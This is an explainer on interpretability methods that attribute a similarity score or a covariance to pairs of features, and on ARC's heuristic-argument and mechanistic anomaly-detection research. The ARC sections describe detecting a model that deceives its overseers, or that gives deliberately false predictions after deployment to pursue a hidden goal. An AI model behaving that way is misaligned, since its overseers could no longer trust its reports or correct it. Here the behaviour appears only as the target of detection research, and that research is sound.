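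One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the true matches are known. The tables from BiLRP were closer to the true matches than those from three simpler methods. On real images, BiLRP revealed some unexpected reasons for high similarity. An image network gave a high score to pairs of old astronomical illustrations whose contents were the same except for a rotation. BiLRP attributed most of this score to fixed elements at the center or the border, which matched without any rotation, so the score doesn't show that the network recognizes rotated patterns.

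A second line of work extends integrated gradients to pairs of features. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) does this for models that encode both inputs with the same network. The attributions to all pairs add up exactly to the similarity score, provided the reference input has zero similarity to every input. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the exact version requires fine-tuning the model, but an approximate version works on existing models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

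Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, apply the approximate version to CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption fits an image. If f(x, y) is the score for image x and caption y, and r and q are a black image and an empty caption, they start from

f(x, y) − f(r, y) − f(x, q) + f(r, q)

Because the score is a sum of products, this expression factors. It equals the sum, over the numbers in the embeddings, of the image's deviation times the caption's deviation, where each deviation is measured from the reference input instead of from a training average.

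Moeller and colleagues checked whether the tables link words to the right parts of the picture. For OpenAI's original CLIP on a standard set of captioned photographs, the image patch with the most credit for an object's name fell inside the box drawn around that object 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best of the four alternative methods. When a photograph contained two named objects, the credit between one object's name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases.

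Single-feature explanations do badly on scenes with several objects. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, combined four images into a grid and measured how much of the credit connected each object's name to the correct image. Their own method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption, records how the score changes, and fits a formula with one term for each feature and one for each pair. The Metagame paper of 2026 repeats the test with newer methods. It takes a feature's credit from an existing single-feature method and calculates how much each other feature changes that credit. The table gives some of its results for grids with four named objects, where random credit would score 0.25:

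| Method | What it credits | CLIP | MetaCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Single features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Single features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| FIxLIP | Pairs | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| exCLIP (the method of Moeller and colleagues) | Pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | Pairs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Meta-Attention | Pairs | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The single-feature methods score no better than chance because a map of important patches does not show which word each patch matched. The ranking of the pairwise methods is less certain. In the 2025 experiments, FIxLIP did better than the method of Moeller and colleagues on tests that remove or insert parts of the input, probably because FIxLIP also includes single-feature effects and pairs within the image or within the caption.

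Researchers have begun to use both kinds of table elsewhere. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the method of Moeller and colleagues to model where people look, and *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a biomedical model.

### The cost of a large table

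Calculating the table for two outputs takes only two ordinary attributions and then d² multiplications. A similarity score takes more computation because it is a sum of many products. With h numbers in each embedding, BiLRP takes 2h runs of LRP, so Eberle and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 100 numbers before explaining them.

The bigger problem is the number of pairs, which is about 268 million for a 128 × 128 image with its 16,384 pixels. Eberle and colleagues pooled the entries into larger blocks, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also omits entries near zero.

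Methods that hide parts of the input also need more runs of the model. One version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches, and with a caption of 30 word pieces this makes 25,425 pairs. In their experiments, Baniecki and colleagues calculated about 2 million similarity scores for each FIxLIP explanation. They estimate that related single-feature methods take about a second. One can reduce the computation by keeping only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a word piece, or only the pairs among the 72 features with the most individual credit. The second shortcut could miss a pair whose members matter only in combination. The Metagame methods are much faster in this setting and reportedly need about as much computation as single-feature methods.

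Pooling features can make it look as if a single feature caused both outputs. For example, if we combine u and v into one group called "disturbances", the 4 in case B moves from the off-diagonal entry (u, v) to the group's diagonal entry.

### What an off-diagonal entry can mean

In the vault example, a large off-diagonal entry is suspicious because u and v are independent in training. Real features often aren't independent. In the earlier network that copies x₁ to output a and x₂ to output b, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. If each feature's credit is its coefficient times its deviation, then on an input where both are 2, the whole product of 4 is in the (x₁, x₂) entry, just as the whole product is in the (u, v) entry in case B. But this pattern is normal for the copying network, and the (x₁, x₂) entry accounts for all of the covariance in training.

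So an off-diagonal entry may come from a coincidence between unrelated features or from features that usually occur together. The table for one input does not show which. The averaged training table helps, because its entry for (x₁, x₂) is 0.8 and its entry for (u, v) is 0. But a new input could have high values of x₁ and x₂ for their usual shared reason or because someone had interfered with each, and the table would be the same in both cases.

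The diagonal is not safe either, since it depends on how the attribution method treats correlated features. On an input where x₁ and x₂ are both 1, SHAP gives them credits of 0.6 and 0.4 for output a, and 0.4 and 0.6 for output b. Multiplying these gives:

| | Credit for b: x₁ | Credit for b: x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a: x₁ | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Credit for a: x₂ | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Nearly half of the product, 0.48, is now on the diagonal, although the network uses neither feature for both outputs.

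Some evidence suggests that correlated features cause problems in practice. For each of three CLIP models, Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 failures, which were cases where most of the credit for an object's name fell outside the object's box. About half involved scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where the same objects often appear together. They take this as a sign that CLIP has trouble telling such objects apart. Alternatively, the model may recognize the object well and use its usual surroundings as further evidence for the caption. In either case, the pair of the word "sink" and the patch showing a mirror would receive credit.

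## Tracing how a covariance arises inside the network

A large entry in a table of pairs can come from the data or from the network, and the entries also change with the attribution method. Deriving the covariance from the weights and the input distribution avoids both problems. For two linear outputs, a = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ and b = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ, the derivation takes one line:

Cov(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

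The coefficients α and β come from the network, and the covariances on the right come from the data. A term with i = j is nonzero only if the network uses the same feature for both outputs, and a term with i ≠ j is nonzero only if two different features are correlated. In the vault, the only nonzero term is 1 × 1 × Var(s) = 1. In the network that copies x₁ to a and x₂ to b, the nonzero term is 1 × 1 × Cov(x₁, x₂) = 0.8, so the outputs covary only because the inputs do.

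ARC wants an account of this kind for deep networks, which have no one-line formula. An exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the account has to be an estimate. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes that an explanation should be a "probabilistic heuristic argument". This works by deduction, like a proof, but uses a default guess wherever there is no information about how two quantities are related.

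### The presumption of independence

The default comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for the averages of X and Y and know nothing about their relationship, we estimate

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

which amounts to guessing that their covariance is zero. The guess stands until someone finds an argument for a correlation.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate for x and x + 2 both being prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same default fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of the two is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only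 such pair.

The default can fail inside a computation for the same reason. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit in which two AND gates share an input and feed into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If we treat every gate's inputs as independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the shared input makes the AND gates agree more often than independent gates would.

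Adding a valid argument can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the original estimate of 0 was closer.

Running the network on a thousand inputs and measuring the covariance would be much easier. Christiano and colleagues accept that such evidence is often more convincing than a heuristic argument, since there is less chance of having overlooked something. But they object that it doesn't explain why the covariance has the value it does. Scrambling the network's code until nobody could follow it would leave the measurement unchanged. They call this approach inductive reasoning, since it infers from the observed outputs that some structure must exist, and they want a deductive argument that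 starts from the structure. They don't have a formal definition of the difference.

### Means and covariances in a small circuit

To see what such an argument looks like, take a circuit with two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is

y = (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂)

Mean propagation estimates only averages, one step of the circuit at a time. It adds the averages at an addition and, using the presumption of independence, multiplies them at a multiplication. The two factors have averages of 0 and 1, so the estimate for y is 0.

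Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of the covariance of every pair of quantities. It uses these rules:

- For a sum, Cov(X + Y, W) = Cov(X, W) + Cov(Y, W).
- For the average of a product, E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).
- For the covariance of a product with something else, Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[Y] × Cov(X, W) + E[X] × Cov(Y, W).

The first two rules are exact. The last one leaves out any three-way relationship among X, Y and W that their covariances don't capture, which would be correct if the three were jointly normal. A similar rule gives the variance of a product.

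| Quantity | Mean, from mean propagation | Mean, from covariance propagation | Variance, from covariance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 + z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The second estimate of y's mean is right. Multiplying out gives z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², and the last term averages 1. The methods differ by a covariance that can be traced step by step. Var(z₂) = 1, so Cov(1 + z₂, z₂) = 1, so Cov(1 + z₂, z₁ + z₂) = 1, which adds 1 to the average of the product. These steps explain that y averages 1 because z₂ appears in both factors.

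The same rules give the covariance of two outputs. If we add an input z₃ and a second output w = z₂ + z₃, then Cov(y, w) = 1 × Cov(z₁ + z₂, w) + 0 × Cov(1 + z₂, w) = 1. This value is also exact here, and it comes from the variance of z₂, the common cause of both outputs.

A circuit with n quantities has about n² covariances, and most of them may not matter. In a sparse version of the method, an argument is a list of pairs of quantities whose covariances the method tracks, and it treats every other covariance as zero. We can combine two arguments by merging their lists, or delete pairs from a list to get a sub-explanation.

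Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks, but they give no figures. They add that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate.

### Cumulants

Some relationships among variables don't show up in their covariances. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Each pair is independent, so all three covariances are zero, but any two of the variables determine the third.

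Cumulants measure such relationships. The cumulant of one variable, κ(X), is its mean, and the cumulant of two, κ(X, Y), is their covariance. For three variables,

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

This is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances do not account for. In the coin example, XYZ is always 1 and every other term on the right is 0, so the cumulant is 1. In general, the average of a product of n variables is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups, where each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. Solving for the term with a single group gives the cumulant of order n.

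Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order, or on a chosen list, and treats the rest as zero. This extends the presumption of independence, which sets an unknown covariance to zero, to relationships among more than two variables. The amount of computation grows quickly, since n quantities have roughly nᵈ cumulants of order d.

Treating unknown cumulants as zero can produce impossible results. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We have worked out that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and we have not tracked Cov(X, Z). Setting it to zero gives

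E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

But a square can't have a negative average. If X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, they can't be uncorrelated with each other. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42.

Tracking every covariance would fix this example at a manageable cost. For cumulants of higher order, Christiano and colleagues don't know a fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Their example is a variable with variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100. If its other cumulants are all set to zero, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is −9,085. (The paper prints −8,485, because it leaves a 3 out of the fourth moment.)

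Replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard the information that went into it, and the estimates would no longer add up properly. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator with all the properties they want, and cumulant propagation lacks only one. It doesn't always respect proofs, including the very short proof that squares aren't negative.

### Finding gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to two sensors in a thought experiment with some invented numbers. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at every timestep by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four timesteps, shifted by one cell diagonally.

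Some scientists who know nothing about the rules observe two cells, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each cell's sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the two sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 timesteps later on 0.0001% of timesteps. This pattern actually occurs on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. The covariance of the two readings at a lag of 100 timesteps is therefore 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099.

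The scientists train a model to generate realistic readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 timesteps and outputs what the two sensors would report. We want to explain why its outputs have the same covariance.

The simplest argument treats every cell as independent at every timestep. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, it correctly predicts that about 5% are alive after one timestep. It then predicts about 0.75% after the second, which is much too low because neighboring cells are now correlated. It also predicts that A and B are independent, so it explains none of the covariance.

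A better argument describes a sequence of events. The random starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. The simple argument implies that the cells in the glider's path will probably be empty. If they are, the rules take the glider through A and, 100 timesteps later, through B. The A-B pattern should therefore occur on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is forty times the rate for independent sensors but less than half of the actual rate. ARC mentions errors in both directions: the argument leaves out gliders that form after the start, and it underestimates the amount of debris.

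To recognize a glider on a new example, we check whether the events in the argument happened, namely that the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If so, we attribute the A-B pattern to a glider. If one glider passed through A and a different one through B, the readings would be the same but the argument would not apply, as in case B in the vault.

The check works less well on gliders that form in unusual ways. For example, patterns called glider guns emit a stream of gliders. These are real gliders, but the check would flag them as anomalies because the argument refers to gliders that were in the starting grid. ARC hopes to solve this by identifying the latest common cause of the two readings, but is not sure that will work.

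The example is also unusually easy because the model simulates the grid explicitly, so we know where to look for the glider's five cells. A trained network might represent a glider differently, or not at all.

### Correlations that layer-by-layer tracking loses

The glider argument follows one arrangement of cells through a hundred timesteps. Covariance propagation instead summarizes the distribution of activations at each layer of a network as a list of means and covariances. It computes the next layer's list from this one, so any information not in the list is lost.

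Suppose an early layer computes a function h(x) of the input and keeps the result along with x. Many layers later, the network computes h(x) again from x and compares the two results. They always match, but layer-by-layer tracking can treat them as unrelated.

The simplest case is h(x) = z₁ × z₂, with the same normally distributed inputs as before. Let p be the first result and q the second. The product rule gives

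Cov(p, q) ≈ E[z₂] × Cov(z₁, p) + E[z₁] × Cov(z₂, p) = 0

The true covariance is 1, because p and q are the same number. If the network subtracts one from the other, covariance propagation estimates a variance of 2 for the difference, even though the difference is always zero.

Including the third-order cumulant κ(p, z₁, z₂), which is 1, gives the correct covariance. But more complicated functions need higher orders. Suppose the inputs are coin flips worth +1 or −1, and h(x) is the product of ten of them. Then h(x) is independent of any nine of those inputs, and its dependence on them appears only in the order-11 cumulant of h(x) and all ten. A layer with 1,000 values has more than 10²⁵ groups of 11 to consider.

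We could avoid the high orders by matching each partial product in the first computation with the same partial product in the second. But the network may have discarded the first computation's partial products long before it starts the second, in which case a summary of the current layer doesn't contain them.

A person can easily see that the same function of the same input gives the same result. This explanation is a valid deductive argument, but it concerns two distant parts of the network, and no low-order statistic of a single layer captures it. This matters for the vault because a network might compute the diamond's presence twice, once for the camera prediction and once for the plate prediction. No single internal quantity would then feed both outputs, and explaining their covariance would require recognizing that the two computations are the same.

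### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is another attempt to define "explanation" precisely. An explanation here is a hypothesis about which information each part of the network uses. To test the hypothesis, one replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different input, chosen so that the hypothesis predicts no important change, and measures whether the network's behaviour persists.

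In the vault, we might hypothesize that the covariance depends only on s. If we replace u and v with their values from other training inputs, the covariance of the outputs is still 1, as we would expect under this hypothesis. If we replace s in the camera's calculation but not in the plate's, the covariance drops to 0.

Causal scrubbing handles h(x) correctly because it runs the network, and the two results do match. But it measures the covariance on samples rather than deriving it from the weights. A successful test shows that the named parts are enough to preserve the behaviour on the inputs tested, which for ARC's purposes is still inductive evidence.

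### The turn to outperforming sampling

For several years ARC had no good way to tell whether one of its estimates was accurate enough. In 2025 it chose random sampling as the standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that every kind of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

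- It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what we would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition, but roughly, the estimator must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs, with 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 combinations and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests provide information about only those 100 combinations.

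As stated so far, the principle allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC rules this out by requiring a single explanation to work for many related questions chosen at random.

The motivation is to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ sampled runs to observe it. If we know the events are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

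### Results on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which ARC summarizes in a post, gave the first detailed results. The task is to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network, when its inputs are normally distributed. In the paper's MLPs, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training.

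For networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives these figures:

| | Random sampling | Cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | proportional to ε² | at most proportional to ε² |
| Computing time | proportional to n²/ε² | at most proportional to n/ε² |

Cumulant propagation is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, not for every set of weights. It also applies only when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the network gets wider.

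The researchers also tested networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. Their best algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

Cumulant propagation did even better on rare events. With N samples, we learn very little about an event whose probability is far below 1/N, because we will probably never see it. Cumulant propagation sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%, using about as many operations as N samples would take.

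The algorithms save arithmetic operations, but they often took longer to run than sampling did. ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for real hardware. The computation they require also increases more steeply with the number of layers than sampling's does. Matching sampling in networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width is still an open problem.

I think this is good evidence that cumulant propagation can be accurate, which the 2022 paper could only suggest. But the measured quantities are averages over inputs. A method of this kind could in principle estimate a covariance, which is also an average, but even an accurate estimate doesn't divide the product of deviations on one input into a usual part and an unusual part. And a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so there is no learned common cause to find.

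### Trained networks and current plans

Random weights help because they keep the distribution of activity in each layer close to normal. The algorithm starts from a normal distribution and tracks the lowest-order departures from it. In a trained network, particular high-order departures can matter much more, as in the h(x) example.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its alternative approximates the network's output, before a final nonlinear step, by a polynomial in the inputs and records the polynomial's coefficients during training. In 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on this method but had not finished it.

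Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models ARC describes as "uninterpreted", although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

For larger networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the estimator will need "advice" about which high-order departures to track, updated after every step of training. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. According to the 2026 overview by one of its researchers, ARC intends to watch training for new structure, turn it into advice, use the advice to estimate how often the model will behave catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. He concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial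 example of turning structure into advice.

In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives the project about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than humans make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

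Real data pose a further problem because the 2026 results assume normally distributed inputs. According to the Alignment Research Center overview, it is acceptable to learn about the input distribution from samples, because training may have shaped the network to look good to us but has not shaped the outside world. In the vault example, we could therefore count how often thieves come, but we would have to derive from the weights how a theft changes both predictions.

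## Applying an explanation of training data to one new input

Suppose we have derived the covariance of the camera and plate predictions from the weights, and the derivation uses the state of the diamond as an intermediate variable. We then get a new input x* on which both predictions indicate that the diamond is safe. The derivation concerns an average over the training data and contains nothing about x*. To apply it to x*, we need a rule that turns each of its steps into a claim about a single input.

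The Alignment Research Center has not settled on a rule of this kind, but there are several partial proposals, and we can calculate what each would do in small examples.

### The question for a single output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with a single number f, such as how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input x*, ARC then asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variance of f in training. ARC points out that this differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a network might handle an ordinary input abnormally or an unusual input in the normal way.

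ARC hopes the distinction would also cover a network that predicts videos accurately in training but, once deployed, gives deliberately false predictions to pursue a hidden goal. The same parts of the network might be active in both periods, but its predictions would vary in training because its picture of the world varied, and after deployment because its strategy varied.

We estimate f(x*) to find out what the output would be if only the mechanisms in the explanation were at work, and then compare this estimate with the actual output. The estimate isn't meant to save computation, since running the network once gives the exact value. ARC's estimates for wide random networks, by contrast, are useful because they give an average without running the network at all.

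### Wick products

Take one multiplication inside a network, c = a × b. Let μ_a and μ_b be the training averages of a and b, let σ_ab be their covariance, and write ε(a) for the deviation of a on the input we are looking at. Since a = μ_a + ε(a) and b = μ_b + ε(b), multiplying out gives

c = μ_a μ_b + μ_a ε(b) + μ_b ε(a) + ε(a) ε(b)

The last term is the product of deviations, and its training average is σ_ab. Subtracting that average leaves the Wick product:

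ε(a, b) = ε(a) ε(b) − σ_ab

We can therefore write c as

c = μ_a μ_b + σ_ab + μ_a ε(b) + μ_b ε(a) + ε(a, b)

The first two terms sum to the average of c, as in covariance propagation. The other three each average to zero over the training data, and their sum is the deviation of c from that average on this input.

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) defines the Wick product for any number of variables. To compute it on one input, we multiply the variables' values on that input, then subtract the contributions of all the smaller groups of variables and the overall average. The paper proves that the average of the Wick product is always zero.

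### Wick propagation

An argument about the training data can either track σ_ab or presume that a and b are independent. Let π be 1 if it tracks σ_ab and 0 if it doesn't. The argument's estimate of the average of c is then μ_a μ_b + π σ_ab. For a single input, the natural counterpart is

estimate of c = μ_a μ_b + μ_a ε(b) + μ_b ε(a) + π × [σ_ab + ε(a, b)]

The bracketed term is the product of deviations. If the argument accounts for the covariance, we count the product's value on x*. Otherwise, we leave it out.

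In the earlier small circuit y = (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂), let z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2. Both factors are then 3, so y = 9. The factors have averages 0 and 1, so their deviations are 3 and 2. Their covariance is 1, so the Wick product is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The five terms are 0 + 1 + 0 + 3 + 5 = 9. An argument that ignores the covariance omits both the 1 and the 5 and gives an estimate of 3.

Counting ε(a, b) doesn't change the training average, because ε(a, b) averages to zero over the training data. We therefore don't have to keep or drop σ_ab and ε(a, b) together to match that average. But they are two parts of one product, and if we treat a and b as unrelated, we have no reason to count either part.

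Wick propagation is the procedure of carrying such estimates through a whole network, one step at a time. The idea is tentative, and its proposer warned that the details could be wrong. The algebra for a single multiplication is exact, but the choice of what to drop is a proposal.

An argument can also give the correct average but be useless on a single input. Suppose c = z₁ × z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Ignoring their covariance gives the correct average of 0, but it also gives an estimate of 0 on every input, because all of the variation in c is in the Wick product. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation of the variance of f, as ARC does, instead of only its average.

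### Following a covariance back to its source

Wick propagation could also fail if we track a covariance too late. In the vault, we could multiply the camera and plate outputs at the end and track their covariance as a single pair. We would then count the whole product of their deviations on every input, whatever produced it, so the sensors' agreement in case B would look fully explained.

To avoid this, we have to follow the covariance back to s. Wick products make this possible because they split across sums in the same way as covariances:

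ε(X + Y, W) = ε(X, W) + ε(Y, W)

In the vault, the covariance and the Wick product each split into four parts, for the pairs (s, s), (s, v), (u, s) and (u, v). Only (s, s) contributes to the covariance, so an argument that includes only that pair therefore gives the exact training covariance. On a single input, its estimate of the product of deviations is s × s.

| Case | Actual product | Estimate from (s, s) | Gap |
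|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |

We can judge these gaps by comparing them with the gap on training inputs, which is s×v + u×s + u×v. That gap has mean 0 and variance 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0001, so its standard deviation is about 0.14. The gap in case B is 28 times that and the gap in case C is 21 times, so this test would flag both. The test is much weaker if the sensors are noisier in training. If u and v had variance 1 there, the standard deviation would be about 1.7, and the gap in case B would be only 2.3 times that.

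Multiplications deeper in the network also cause gaps. When covariance propagation estimates how a product X × Y varies with a third quantity W, it leaves out a three-way term. On a single input, the corresponding omitted term is ε(X, Y) × ε(W). This term can be large on a particular input even if it averages zero over the training data, so some gaps will come from the approximation rather than tampering.

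A more basic problem is that we can't determine from the training covariance which pairs to track. An argument that tracks all four pairs also gives a covariance of 1, because the other three contribute nothing on average. But on a single input it includes the contributions of all four, so it leaves no gap in any of the cases. More generally, an argument that tracks every relationship will reproduce the network's output on every input and never flag anything. Wick propagation can only detect anomalies if something else keeps the argument from including too much.

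### Functions other than products

Most layers of an ordinary network add up weighted activations and apply a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, rather than multiplying two activations together. MacLeod and colleagues therefore extend both cumulants and Wick products to an arbitrary function f.

For two variables, the extension of the covariance compares two averages of f. One uses X and Y as they occur together in the data, and the other draws them independently:

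K = E[f(X, Y)], drawn together − E[f(X, Y)], drawn independently

If f is the product, K is the ordinary covariance. For a single pair of values x and y, we can measure the interaction by

I(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + E[f(X, Y)], drawn independently

The two middle terms are what we would expect if we knew only x or only y. If f is the product, I is the product of deviations. The training average of I is always K, and the generalized Wick product is I(x, y) − K.

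Suppose f is 1 if the camera and plate agree and 0 if they don't. In the earlier vault data, each reading indicates a diamond 90% of the time, and the two readings always agree. Independent readings would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so K = 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. When both readings indicate a diamond, the interaction is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.82 = 0.02. When neither does, it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.82 = 1.62. The average of these two values, weighted by 90% and 10%, is 0.18, which equals K.

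The average of f splits into one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups, so three variables give five terms. The value of f on a single input splits into one term for each subset of the variables, so three variables give eight. MacLeod and colleagues show that we can measure every term in the average by sampling f while drawing different combinations of variables together or separately.

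MacLeod and colleagues note that familiar rules for covariances may fail for K. For example, doubling X doubles its covariance with Y but need not double K. The rule for splitting a sum, which we used to get from the outputs back to s, can also fail. We can still measure how two chosen parts of a network interact, but we no longer get a step-by-step derivation automatically.

In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris explain why they want to measure interactions. If a classifier recognizes a sentence as French, replacing any one word with an English word will hardly change the result, so each word seems unimportant by itself, but replacing all of them changes the result completely. Anyone who assigns credit to one word at a time is in effect assuming the interactions are zero.

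They also suggest how this might help with new inputs. After deployment, the credit for each part of the network will usually differ a little from its credit in training, and it is hard to know when to worry. An interaction between parts that never occurred in training would be a qualitative change. They think this might reveal a model that is deceiving its overseers, because the parts that reason about what the overseers will see would interact in a surprising way.

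In the vault, the interaction of u and v is their product, u × v, which has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training. In case B the product is 4, which is 400 times that standard deviation. But MacLeod and colleagues present anomaly detection only as a possible future use, and the calculation requires already having u and v as separate quantities.

### Scoring the internal activity

We could estimate how likely the network's activations on the new input are, instead of estimating its output. Here, the explanation is a probability distribution over the activations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls this "activation modeling" and gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to each layer. An input is suspicious if its activations are very unlikely under that distribution.

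If the vault's three internal quantities are normal and independent, we can score an input by dividing each quantity by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. The logarithm of the probability density is its maximum minus half this score. We can do the same for the two outputs after allowing for their correlation.

| Case | Score from the outputs a and b | Score from s, u and v |
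|---|---|---|
| A | 3.98 | 4 |
| B | 3.98 | 800 |
| C | 3.98 | 201 |

An average training input scores 2 on the outputs and 3 on the internal quantities, so cases B and C stand out clearly. ARC expects real networks to need a far richer family of distributions than the normal distribution. It would search for a distribution that makes the models of successive layers fit together and explain the behaviour in question.

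A score can be high for reasons unrelated to the outputs. If the network also contained a quantity that affects neither sensor, a value 20 standard deviations from its mean would add 400 to the score. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman makes a similar objection to searching for outliers in the raw activations. Such a search treats every direction as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that don't show up as a linear function of the activations.

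Neyman's alternative is to find the features that explain why the model does well in training and look for outliers in those. A feature could be, for example, the product of three activations. He also proposes using the same features to predict the model's reward on the new input. If they predict the high reward the model actually gets, the usual reasons are enough to explain it. Otherwise, the input is an anomaly.

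These two uses of the features can give different answers. Suppose s is the only feature in the explanation of the vault covariance. In case B, s is 0, its average, so a search for outliers in s finds nothing wrong. Using s to predict the product of the deviations does reveal the problem, because the prediction is 0 and the actual product is 4. The prediction test seems closer to the original question, because it checks whether the usual reasons are sufficient and not just whether they look ordinary.

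### Predicting the loss, or another network's output

The 2024 ARC paper states the prediction test in terms of a network's loss, which is low when the network performs well. Without any arguments, we estimate the loss as if the weights were random, which gives a high number. We look for arguments that bring the estimate of the average training loss down to its true, low value. We then estimate the loss on x* using only those arguments. If the actual loss on x* is low but the estimate is high, the network must be doing well there for some other reason.

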